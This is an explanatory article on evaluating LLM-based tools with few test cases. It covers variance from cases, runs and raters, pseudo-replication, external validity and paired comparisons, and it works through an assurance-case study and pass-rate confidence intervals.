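# Small-sample evaluation of LLM-based tools: external validity, skewed distributions and when descriptive statistics suffice

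## What a small evaluation can estimate

A small-sample evaluation tests a tool on so few independent cases that the usual large-sample formulas become unreliable. For tools built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, this often means between 3 and 100 cases. A case is whatever the tool is tried on, such as a task, a patient, a software system or a user. The evaluator runs the tool on each case, sometimes several times, and a rater scores the outputs. Most people who read the scores want to know about more than the cases tested, such as how the tool will do on next month's work or whether to buy it instead of a rival. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, accordingly treats an evaluation as an experiment whose score is a noisy estimate of a quantity in a wider population.

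These evaluations are small mainly because cases are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys, which cost an estimated $2 million, or roughly $3,900 a contract. More than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath, a test set of about 300 problems. Companies also build private test sets from their own work, and a hospital or law firm may not be allowed to show its files to outside raters. Running the tool costs money too. For *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), experts prepared 26 engineering design tasks, each with a specification, a starter design and a simulation to check the result. The best-scoring model cost about $37 per task, so running it once on all 26 cost nearly $1,000.

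### Five contracts and twenty scores

Suppose a law firm tries a tool that summarises contracts. It runs the tool 4 times on each of 5 contracts and asks one lawyer to mark all 20 summaries out of 100. The scores here are invented.

| Contract | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 85 |
| B | 70 | 82 | 68 | 80 | 75 |
| C | 78 | 66 | 62 | 74 | 70 |
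| D | 57 | 63 | 69 | 51 | 60 |
| E | 31 | 44 | 39 | 26 | 35 |

The mean, the sum of the scores divided by their number, is 65. The median of the five contract averages, the middle value when they are put in order, is 70. The two differ because contract E lowers the mean without changing the median. Both are descriptive statistics, so they summarise only the cases tested.

Scores like these vary for three reasons. Contracts differ in difficulty, which is why the averages range from 35 to 85. The tool's output also varies between runs on the same contract, because an LLM picks its words partly by chance, and on contract D the scores ranged from 51 to 69. Finally, raters differ, and a stricter lawyer might have taken several points off every summary. The table doesn't show differences between raters because only one lawyer did the marking.

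Variance is roughly the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Within a contract, the variance from run to run averages 50, a standard deviation of about 7 points. The variance of the five contract averages is 362.5. Run-to-run noise accounts for 12.5 of that (50 divided by 4 runs), which leaves 350 for real differences between contracts, a standard deviation of about 19 points.

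### What more runs can and cannot do

For the mean score over n cases, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the variance as a sum of two parts:

variance of the mean = (between-case variance) / n + (run variance) / (n × runs per case)

The variance of the firm's observed mean has two parts. Differences in difficulty between the five contracts contribute 350/5 = 70, and noise between runs contributes 50/20 = 2.5, because each contract was run four times. The total is 72.5. Its square root, 8.5 points, is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the mean the firm observed and the mean it would get from an unlimited supply of such contracts.

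| Contracts × runs | Part from contracts | Part from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 1 | 70 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 5 × 4 | 70 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 × 40 | 70 | 0.25 | 8.4 |
| 10 × 2 | 35 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| 20 × 1 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Increasing the number of runs from twenty to two hundred on the same five contracts would hardly have improved the estimate. Running the tool once on each of twenty contracts would have used the same number of runs as the firm's design and nearly halved the standard error. When the total number of runs is fixed, so is the second part of the formula, and only adding cases can reduce the variance.

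A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, though any single interval either contains it or does not. For the firm, Student's t, a standard method for few cases, gives an interval that extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from 41 to 89. Pass-or-fail scores need other methods.

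Real evaluations show the same pattern. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. The average over all 1,664 runs was 44.2%, but the 95% interval still ran from 28.1% to 60.4%. Based on their published variances, variation between runs contributed about a hundredth as much to that uncertainty as differences between questions.

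An analyst who treated the firm's 20 scores as 20 independent observations would get a standard error of 4.2, half the correct figure. This mistake is pseudo-replication, which means counting repeated measurements of one case as separate cases. The unit of analysis, or what counts as one independent observation, is the contract. Chandrahas and Miller both warn against the mistake. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller's remedy is to average the runs within each case, then compute the standard error from the case averages. For the firm, that is the square root of 362.5/5, again 8.5.

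Repeat runs help more when run noise is large. Miller gives the example of a pass-or-fail test in which the model's chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. A second run per question cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. If the tool gives the same result every time, one run per task is enough. An evaluator who has run each task only once cannot tell which case applies, so *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes spending part of a fixed budget on repeats.

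Adding runs or cases does not reduce the error from relying on one rater. If lawyers differ in severity, the variance of the estimate has a third component, equal to the variance between raters divided by the number of raters. Suppose their severity has a standard deviation of 6 points, and so a variance of 36. The firm would have to guess this figure because it used only one lawyer. The total variance then rises from 72.5 to 108.5, and the standard error rises to 10.4 points. In the design with twenty contracts, the single lawyer would account for nearly two thirds of the remaining variance. This is still a simplification, since lawyers may also disagree about particular contracts.

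Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a related effect in 350,000 judgments by LLM raters, using reliability, the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between the systems under test. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, two judges reached a reliability of 0.75 with 30 items, while a single judge needed 77. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items. However, one judge was enough when the judges chose between two outputs instead of scoring them one at a time.

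Adding a second rater improves reliability more than asking the same rater to mark again. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated LLM raters scoring 120 pieces of writing by language learners. Repeated scorings by one model with one set of instructions agreed almost perfectly (.91 to .94). The reliability of a single scoring was .74 when differences between models and between wordings of the instructions counted as error. Five repeats with the same model and wording raised it to .78, whereas four scorings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to .88. Because the data are simulated, the figures illustrate the arithmetic but are weak evidence of how much real raters differ.

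### From these contracts to others like them

The firm could claim, without any inference, that the tool averaged 65 on these five contracts as this lawyer marked them. It could go slightly further and estimate what the tool would average if run on the same five again. Only run noise matters for that estimate, so the standard error falls to 1.6 and the 95% interval is 62 to 68.

The claim that the tool would average about 65 on similar contracts is much stronger, and it needs the wider interval, 41 to 89. The two intervals also differ greatly in real data. Momeni and colleagues ran one model, Sonnet 5.5, three times on all 26 of their design tasks and got a mean score of 0.316 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the tasks held fixed, the 95% interval was 0.305 to 0.326. When they also let the choice of tasks vary, it was 0.230 to 0.400, about eight times as wide.

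*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develops a statistical model for this kind of problem. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, names the two targets benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

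Sometimes only performance on the fixed set matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) mentions a driving theory test whose questions are public, and famous open problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem. In most evaluations, though, the difficulty is both the width of the interval and external validity, i.e. how far a result holds for untested cases, users, models and times. External validity depends on how the test cases were selected.

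In *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, Baltes and Ralph (2020) define the population as everything the researcher wants to learn about, the sampling frame as the (usually incomplete) list of it, and the sample as what the researcher studies. If a firm lists all the contracts it signed last year and picks five at random, every contract has the same chance of selection, and the confidence interval is for the average over last year's contracts. It does not apply to next year's contracts or another firm's, because those were not on the list.

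If a partner instead hands over five contracts that happened to be on the desk, the firm has a convenience sample, chosen for ease of access. The standard error formula still gives 8.5, but Miller derives it by assuming that the questions are drawn at random from a hypothetical, unseen population, and these contracts were not. The sample may overrepresent short, recent contracts, for example, if those are the ones that tend to end up on desks.

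Even so, convenience samples are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that 12.3% used only convenience sampling, 27.0% used it in part, and 17.1% used at least some random sampling. In software engineering research, Baltes and Ralph found that 17 of 204 sampling steps were random. Researchers often have little choice, because random sampling requires a list of possible participants, and *Worse Than Spam* (2017) notes that there is often no such list for professional developers.

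A convenience sample needs an argument that its cases resemble the ones of interest. Baltes and Ralph list several such arguments, though none guarantees a representative sample. The firm could compare its five contracts with its whole archive on length, type and age, and show that they match. It could choose contracts that differ as much as possible, which makes it less likely that a whole category is missing but also makes the average less meaningful. Or it could argue that the effect is the same everywhere, so any sample will do, but that would be hard to believe for contract summaries, with averages from 35 to 85.

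A small sample can be unrepresentative even if it is random. In an example from Baltes and Ralph, a researcher randomly selects 10 projects from a list on which 70% are open source, and only 4 of the 10 are open source. A result of 4 or fewer happens about one time in twenty. With five cases, a carefully chosen sample may well resemble the population more closely than a random one, but it lacks the mathematical basis for a confidence interval.

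### Whether one tool is better than another

Suppose the firm runs a second tool on the same five contracts, again four times each with the same lawyer, and the average scores are 73, 77, 62, 50 and 38. The second tool's mean is 60, five points below the first's. If the tools had been tested on different sets of five contracts, the standard error of that gap would be about 11 points, too large to tell a better tool from an easier set of contracts. Because both tools were tested on the same contracts, the firm can subtract the second tool's score from the first's on each one, which gives differences of +12, −2, +8, +10 and −3. This cancels most of the variation in difficulty and reduces the standard error to 3.1 points. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. The 95% interval for the gap still includes zero, running from −4 to 14.

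A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real difference. If the tools were equally good, each of the five differences could as easily have had the opposite sign. The five signs have 32 possible combinations, and in 8 of them the average gap is at least five points in either direction, so p = 8/32 = 0.25. The software Chandrahas describes counts combinations this way for up to 12 cases. A gap this large would therefore not be unusual between equally good tools. The result doesn't mean there is a 25% probability that the tools are equally good, nor does it show that they are.

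Repeated runs help more when comparing two tools than when estimating one tool's average, because the comparison largely cancels differences in difficulty and run noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. If the second tool varies as much between runs as the first, run noise accounts for about half the variance of the five differences, and unlimited runs would reduce the standard error from 3.1 to about 2.2. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that run noise typically exceeds question noise when both models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 if the analyst ignores the pairing. The required difference falls to 8 points with pairing, and to 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaged runs.

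A claim that the first tool is better in general also requires the same assumptions as generalizing from a single tool's score. The five contracts must represent the firm's other contracts, and the lawyer's preferences must represent those of other readers. A lawyer who knows which tool wrote which summary may also favour one of them. If the firm only wants to know which tool this lawyer rated higher on these five contracts, it can already report that the first did better on three of the five, by an average of five points.

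## Four systems and 320 outputs: a tool that writes assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe, secure or reliable. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices use them to show that they have met a standard. Engineers mostly write assurance cases by hand. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), Odu, Belle and colleagues mention that a case for an air traffic control system may fill more than 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. To save time, engineers often start with a pattern, a template based on earlier cases, and replace its placeholders with details of the new system. "{System} satisfies security requirements" becomes "ACAS Xu satisfies security requirements", and one branch of the template may become several, one for each threat.

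Odu and colleagues tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, could fill in such patterns. Both models are old, so their scores don't show what current tools can do. The study is useful here because its many outputs come from only a few systems, and because the published medians are complete enough for anyone to recompute the results.

### How four systems became 320 outputs

Odu and colleagues started with 92 publications on assurance case patterns, which they had collected for an earlier review. They picked five systems for which the literature contained both a pattern and a case that people had built from it. One, a DeepMind program that diagnoses retinal disease from eye scans, became the worked example in the prompts. The other four were the test systems, and their published cases were the reference answers.

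The prompts could contain three kinds of help: the worked example, general information about the notation and about filling in patterns, and domain information about the system in question. Including or omitting each kind gave eight prompt set-ups, numbered Experiments 2 to 9. All eight also included the pattern itself, rewritten as a list of logical statements. Experiment 1 included neither the pattern nor any of the help. Each of the two models ran five times on each of the four systems in each of the eight set-ups, giving 4 × 2 × 8 × 5 = 320 outputs.

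Odu and colleagues compared each output with the reference answer using three automatic measures. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between vectors that represent the two texts. Exact match, despite its name, can take any value from 0 to 1, because they computed it with a software library for approximate string comparison.

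The table shows the median exact-match scores over five runs in Experiment 6, which included the worked example and the domain information but not the general information. Odu and colleagues considered this set-up the best.

| System | What it is | Placeholders in the pattern | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance for drones | 10 | 0.77 | 0.56 | +0.21 |
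| BlueROV2 | Underwater vehicle | 8 | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| GPCA | Infusion pump for pain relief | 21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| IM Software | Instant-messaging server | 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.02 |

All three measures score an output by its similarity to one published reference, not by the soundness of its argument. In one output for the underwater vehicle, GPT-4o wrote 42 elements where the reference has 24, apparently in part because it developed two branches left unfinished in the reference. An engineer might welcome the extra work, but it makes the output less similar to the reference. Partly for this reason, two of the researchers also rated the Experiment 6 outputs by hand.

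The measures also ignore how the elements of the argument connect. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) reused the GPT-4o outputs and compared them with the references element by element. On average, about 75% of the human-written elements matched an element in the output. Agreement on which element supports which was much lower, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.50. Both figures are rough. Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o infer the links afterwards, which may explain some of the disagreement, and their published formula sets no minimum similarity for a match.

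### What counts as one observation

Odu and colleagues report that the standard deviation between runs was close to zero, so the five runs of a set-up gave almost the same score. On each measure, the 320 outputs therefore amount to about 64 distinct results, one for each combination of system, model and set-up. Those 64 results concern only four systems. The sample size is 320, 64 or four, depending on the claim.

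| Claim | One observation is | Number in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Another run on ACAS Xu would score about the same | a run | 5 per set-up |
| The tool would do as well on a new system | a system | 4 |
| The result does not depend on the worked example | an example | 1, or 5 in a side experiment |
| LLMs in general can do this task | a model | 2, both from OpenAI |

The second claim matters most to a buyer, because a tool that writes assurance cases is useful only for systems that do not have one yet. The unit of analysis for that claim is the system, so the sample size is four.

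GPT-4o's four medians in Experiment 6 were 0.77, 0.80, 0.22 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.47, which is at least 0.25 away from every system's median. Their median, 0.50, also falls in the gap between 0.22 and 0.77. The four values describe the result better than either average, and there are few enough to report them all.

The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.36, so the standard error of their mean is 0.18. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval using Student's t extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.11 to 1.05. It includes impossible scores below 0 and above 1 because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution and ignores the limits of the scale, whereas these scores form two clusters. Removing the impossible values leaves an interval from 0 to 1, which includes every possible average.

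Suppose an analyst instead treated all 20 GPT-4o runs from Experiment 6 as separate observations. The runs hardly differ, so this would in effect count each of the four medians five times, a mistake called pseudo-replication. The standard error would shrink from 0.18 to 0.07, and the interval would run from 0.32 to 0.62. That interval looks informative but contains none of the four systems' scores. Odu and colleagues did not compute such an interval, but a reader who takes 320 to be the sample size makes the same mistake informally.

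A sample of four also makes it hard to explain why the scores differ. Odu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low scores on the infusion pump and the messaging server. These include patterns that do not state clearly how many times a branch should repeat, and complex patterns, such as the pump's, which has 21 placeholders. But the messaging server had the lowest scores of all, and its pattern has only 9 placeholders, fewer than the pattern for ACAS Xu, which scored high. Many other features separate the two high scorers from the two low ones just as well. The high scorers both concern vehicles, and their published cases date from 2021 and 2023, while the cases for the low scorers date from 2017. Four systems are too few to show which of these differences matters, if any does.

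The same question comes up when other researchers reuse the outputs. Ikhwantri and Marijan combined 185 GPT-4o outputs from the 2024 study and the five human-written cases with cases from two other studies, then trained classifiers to tell human-written cases from LLM-written ones. The best classifiers were right about 97% of the time on a test set of 61 LLM-written and 11 human-written cases, where always answering "LLM" would have been right 85% of the time. But the 185 outputs describe only five systems, and outputs about the same system share much of their wording. To test whether such a classifier works on new systems, an evaluator has to keep all the outputs about each system together, in either the training data or the test data.

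### GPT-4o against GPT-4 Turbo

Odu and colleagues report that GPT-4o had the higher median in 77% of comparisons, and a recount of their published medians confirms this. Four systems, eight set-ups and three measures give 96 comparisons. GPT-4o had the higher median in 74 of them and GPT-4 Turbo in 16, and the two tied in 6.

The 96 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse four systems and the three measures all score the same texts. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence for a difference between the models, since equally good models would then produce a split at least as uneven as 74 to 16 less than once in a billion times. On the messaging server, GPT-4o won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, so the later comparisons added very little to the first few. The table shows the wins on each system separately and GPT-4o's average lead on each measure over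 the eight set-ups.

| System | GPT-4o wins | GPT-4 Turbo wins | Ties | Lead in exact match | Lead in BLEU | Lead in semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 19 | 3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| BlueROV2 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPCA | 18 | 5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| IM Software | 23 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

GPT-4o was ahead on all four systems. If the two models were equally good, one of them would still lead on all four one time in eight. GPT-4o's average lead was small on all three metrics. In exact match it was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.15. The interval was 0.01 to 0.13 for BLEU and −0.02 to 0.13 for semantic similarity. This is some evidence that GPT-4o was slightly better at this task, but intervals from four differences depend heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

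A count of wins also doesn't show their size, since a win by 0.01 counts as much as one by 0.35. In Experiment 6, the exact-match differences were 0.21 for ACAS Xu and −0.01, −0.01 and 0.02 for the other three systems. The mean difference is 0.05 across all four systems, but zero without ACAS Xu.

The comparison also depends on the worked example. Odu and colleagues chose the DeepMind case at random, then checked whether the choice mattered by repeating Experiment 2, the set-up with all three kinds of help. They used each of the five systems in turn as the example and tested on the other four. On the underwater vehicle, GPT-4o's exact-match score was 0.65 with the DeepMind example but only 0.20 or 0.21 with each of the others. GPT-4 Turbo beat it with every example, scoring between 0.72 and 0.78.

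GPT-4o scored higher on exact match in 14 of the 20 pairings of example and test system, but its average was lower than GPT-4 Turbo's, 0.39 against 0.41. The BLEU averages were practically equal. GPT-4o kept its lead only in semantic similarity, by 0.05. Semantic similarity for the underwater vehicle hardly changed with the example, so GPT-4o's low exact-match scores on that system probably reflect the wording or arrangement of the text more than its content. Four of the eight set-ups behind the 77% figure used the DeepMind example, and the figure might well have been different with another one.

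Odu and colleagues conclude that domain information raised the scores on all three measures, but the published medians show a clear rise only in semantic similarity, which averages 0.59 without domain information and 0.78 with it. BLEU barely changes (0.40 to 0.42), and exact match doesn't improve (0.47 to 0.46). The gain in semantic similarity was 0.36 for the infusion pump, 0.27 for the underwater vehicle and 0.14 for the messaging server, but close to zero for ACAS Xu. These gains are mostly much larger than the differences between the models, and each is measured within a single system, so the rise in semantic similarity is the study's clearest finding for the first three systems.

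The evidence that a worked example helps is weaker. Odu and colleagues ranked the set-ups and concluded that those with an example did better. On average, the example raised BLEU from 0.39 to 0.43 and semantic similarity from 0.68 to 0.69, but lowered exact match from 0.48 to 0.46.

### From published cases to new projects

Odu and colleagues group threats under internal, construct and conclusion validity, with no separate heading for external validity. Their discussion still includes several limits on generalising, but omits others.

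Odu and colleagues acknowledge that they had only published, partial cases. Companies rarely release full assurance cases because they are long and often confidential, and the researchers wrote to the developers of some of the cases, usually without success. The five cases in the dataset have between 23 and 27 elements each, a tiny fraction of what a 500-page document would contain. The cases also come from papers that set out to demonstrate a pattern, so they presumably fit their patterns better than a case from an ordinary project would. The reference for ACAS Xu is partly the researchers' own work. The published version filled in only part of the pattern, so they completed the rest by replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu". They list this as a possible source of human error. A model could also match those elements by making the same substitution.

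Odu and colleagues took the domain information from the same papers that contain the reference cases, and they worry that it may have left out important details. It may also have revealed too much of the reference cases. An engineer starting a new project has design documents and test results, but no paper in which someone has already selected the facts that belong in the argument. The large gain in semantic similarity may therefore be smaller in practice.

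A further threat is that the cases may have been in the models' training data. Odu and colleagues acknowledge that the cases were published before both models' 2023 knowledge cut-offs. To address this, they rewrote the patterns as logical statements, a form new to the models. However, the output is still compared with the same published case. Experiment 1 provides some evidence against simple recall, because no median exact-match score exceeded 0.05 when the models received little more than the system's name. Adding the pattern could still have triggered recall that the name alone did not.

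Odu and colleagues present the spread over aviation, automotive, medical and computing systems as a strength, and this variety does make the results less likely to reflect the practices of a single industry. But with one test system per domain, nobody can separate the effect of the domain from the effect of the system. The infusion pump's low scores might be due to medical devices in general or to that pump in particular. The researchers do not list the small number of systems as a threat to validity.

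They do list one sample-size problem, the number of runs. They write that five may be too few to capture the variation in the models' outputs, and they plan to do more. But their scores hardly varied between runs, which suggests that more runs would add little.

They also do not list the replacement of models. Their paper names GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo but does not give exact versions or run dates. When Ikhwantri and Marijan extended the dataset, they had no access to GPT-4 Turbo. They used only GPT-4o and supported that choice by citing the 2024 comparison, whose result came from four systems and one main worked example.

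### What authors should report, and what they do report

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed advice on these points. A group of 22 researchers wrote the guidelines and last revised them in May 2026. Requirements are marked "must" and recommendations "should". Odu and colleagues could not have followed the guidelines, which came out after their assurance-case study, but the study shows what the guidelines would change.

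Authors must give the exact version of the model or tool, its configuration and the date of the experiment. Odu and colleagues report the configuration, including the default randomness setting, but not the version or the date. Without a date, readers cannot tell which GPT-4 produced a result. Baltes and colleagues show why this matters with a finding that GPT-4's accuracy on a simple mathematical task fell from 84% to 51% within three months.

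They also require authors to explain why each measure suits the study, and do not accept its use in earlier papers as a sufficient reason. Odu and colleagues define their measures but justify exact match and BLEU largely by pointing to earlier work. Authors should also justify the number of runs, for example by checking that the results stop changing as runs accumulate. They should describe how they selected the test problems and, if they used a convenience sample, discuss how this affects their conclusions. Following that last recommendation would have led Odu and colleagues to ask what four published cases represent.

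Baltes and colleagues require researchers who compare models to use inferential statistics, not just summary figures. In very small evaluations, this requirement can do harm if the unit of analysis is wrong. A test on all 96 comparisons would meet the requirement as worded and give a p-value below one in a billion, but it would treat four systems as if they were 96. A test that counts wins over the four systems could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the same model won on all four. Baltes and colleagues name suitable tests but do not specify what counts as one observation, so the researcher has to decide that first. In this study, a table of the four differences is more informative than either p-value.

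Finally, authors must discuss the limits of their results, including possible leakage of test material into training data, and state whether they examined how far the results generalise to other models and other times. Baltes and colleagues distinguish five kinds of generalisation:

- from the tested models to others
- from the tested configurations to others
- from research conditions to practice
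- from a sample of people to a wider population
- from one time to another

The assurance-case study is strongest on the second item on the list, with eight set-ups and five worked examples. It has only two models for the first item and nothing for the third or fifth. The list has no separate item for generalizing from tested cases to untested ones, which matters most for a tool like this. The guidelines cover that only in part, through advice on selecting test problems and a warning about studies that look at too few languages, tasks or application domains.

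*The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 software engineering studies in which an LLM did part of the research work, such as classifying bug reports or screening papers. It counts the 69 tasks LLMs did, rather than the papers, because a paper may discuss the risks of one use of an LLM and ignore those of another. The studies reported at least one threat to validity that came from the LLM for 30 of the 69 tasks (43.5%).

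Gomes and colleagues found 33 reported threats and sorted them by type. Sixteen concerned construct validity, mostly the worry that the model had put items into the wrong categories. Only one concerned external validity: that results from one model might not hold for later versions or other models. They think this low count may reflect an oversight in the literature rather than a low risk.

These figures do not apply directly to evaluations of tools, because the review covers LLMs used as research assistants, not LLMs being evaluated. The count also includes only threats that authors explicitly tied to their use of an LLM, so it excludes general remarks about small samples. Still, the result fits the assurance-case study, in which the researchers discussed training data and the number of runs but not the number of systems or the replacement of models.

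### The claim that four systems support

Odu and colleagues conclude that LLMs can generate relatively good assurance cases when the prompt contains software engineering knowledge, and that GPT-4o outperforms GPT-4 Turbo in most of their experiments. Their data support a narrower claim about four small published cases, and how well either model would have done on a fifth system is unknown. For these four, the 2024 versions of both models wrote drafts that varied widely in how closely they resembled the originals. With the prompt that the researchers judged best, GPT-4o's median exact-match scores were about 0.8 for a collision avoidance system and an underwater vehicle, 0.2 for an infusion pump and 0.1 for a messaging server. Adding domain information from the papers behind the cases made the drafts clearly more similar in content to the originals for three of the four systems. With the DeepMind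 case as the only worked example, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo on average on every system, but with other examples GPT-4 Turbo came much closer to the original wording for the underwater vehicle.

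## Twenty pass-or-fail questions: a tool-use benchmark

The contract summaries and assurance cases were scored on a scale. Many tests of LLM tools record only whether the tool passed or failed each case, which gives a pass rate such as 17 out of 20. The simple textbook formula for the uncertainty of a pass rate is unreliable on tests this small. Bowyer and colleagues show this with a 20-question benchmark from LangChain, a company that makes software for building LLM applications.

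LangChain's *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023) describes a test in which a model gets 26 tools, each of which types one letter of the alphabet on a virtual sheet of paper. The model has to type a given string, such as "cat" or "communication", and then stop. Models failed surprisingly often in 2023. One that had to type "aaaa" typed the four letters, then typed four more. Those models are long out of date, so the benchmark matters here only for its size of 20 cases, one per string.

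### Where the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval for a pass rate p on n cases is:

p ± 1.96 × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error. The number 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. Twenty observations are not many for this approximation, especially when nearly all are passes.

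Suppose a model passes 17 of the 20 questions. Its pass rate is 0.85, the standard error is sqrt(0.85 × 0.15/20) = 0.080, and the interval is 0.85 ± 0.156, or 0.69 to 1.01, which extends above the maximum possible pass rate of 1. If the model passes all 20, p(1 − p) and the standard error are both zero. The interval then runs from 1.00 to 1.00, as if 20 passes had proved that the model never fails. The same happens with any pilot that records no failures.

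Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in the intervals they computed for the models on LangChain's benchmark and on 15 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition. They give a formula for when the limits become impossible. With 20 questions, the upper limit exceeds 1 for every score from 17 to 19, the scores a good tool is likely to get.

LangChain's own error bars extend one standard error each way, so even on a large test they would contain the true value only about 68% of the time. On another of its tests, where the model looks up facts in three tables, GPT-4 answered 19 of 20 questions correctly. The error bar for that score runs from 0.90 to 1.00, but a proper 95% interval starts at about 0.76.

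The interval's coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, can also fall far below 95%. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, it will pass all 20 questions in 36% of tests (0.95²⁰), and each time the usual interval will be the single value 1.00, which misses the true accuracy. Scores of 15 or below also give intervals that miss it, but they are rare, so the actual coverage is 64%.

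### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The main error in the usual formula is that it estimates the noise from the observed score. A perfect score then makes the noise look like zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 90% will sometimes get a perfect score too. Wilson's 1927 method corrects this by computing a standard error from each possible true accuracy. Its interval contains every accuracy that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed score.

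Take a score of 20 out of 20. If the true accuracy were 0.80, the standard error would be sqrt(0.80 × 0.20/20) = 0.089, and the observed score of 1.00 would be 2.24 standard errors away. That is too far, so 0.80 is outside the interval. If the true accuracy were 0.84, the score would be 1.95 standard errors away, so 0.84 is just inside. Solving for the exact limits gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are:

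[p + z²/2n ± z × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 17 out of 20, z²/2n is 0.096 and the denominator is 1.192. The centre is (0.85 + 0.096)/1.192 = 0.794, and the interval extends 0.154 on either side, from 0.64 to 0.95. The centre is below the observed 0.85 because the true accuracy has more room to be lower than to be higher. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00.

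Clopper and Pearson's method, from 1934, uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. The lower limit is the accuracy at which a tool would have a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as high as it did. The upper limit is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of scoring no higher than it did. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit is the 20th root of 0.025, which is 0.83. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy, but coverage is usually higher, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

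The third method, which is Bayesian, starts with a probability distribution for the true accuracy (the prior) and updates it with the data. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the updated distribution after s passes and f failures is the Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, so 17 passes out of 20 give Beta(18, 4). The middle 95% of this distribution is called a credible interval. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true value, provided that the prior is acceptable.

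| Passes out of 20 | Usual | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28–0.72 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.27–0.73 | 0.30–0.70 |
| 17 | 0.69–1.01 | 0.64–0.95 | 0.62–0.97 | 0.64–0.95 |
| 19 | 0.85–1.05 | 0.76–0.99 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.76–0.99 |
| 20 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 |

The usual interval is adequate for a score of 10 out of 20 but gets worse as the score approaches 0 or 20. The other three are nearly the same, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the usual formula. All three are also wide, so a buyer cannot tell from 17 passes in 20 whether a tool passes 70% or 90% of the time. With 80 questions and the same pass rate, Wilson's interval would be half as wide, at 0.76–0.91.

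Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or the Beta interval for a single pass rate and consider Clopper-Pearson too cautious. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes Clopper-Pearson's drawback as modest and treats the choice of interval as a matter of taste, as long as researchers avoid the usual formula. It prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two passes and two failures to the data, then applies the usual formula. For 17 out of 20, that gives roughly 0.63 to 0.95.

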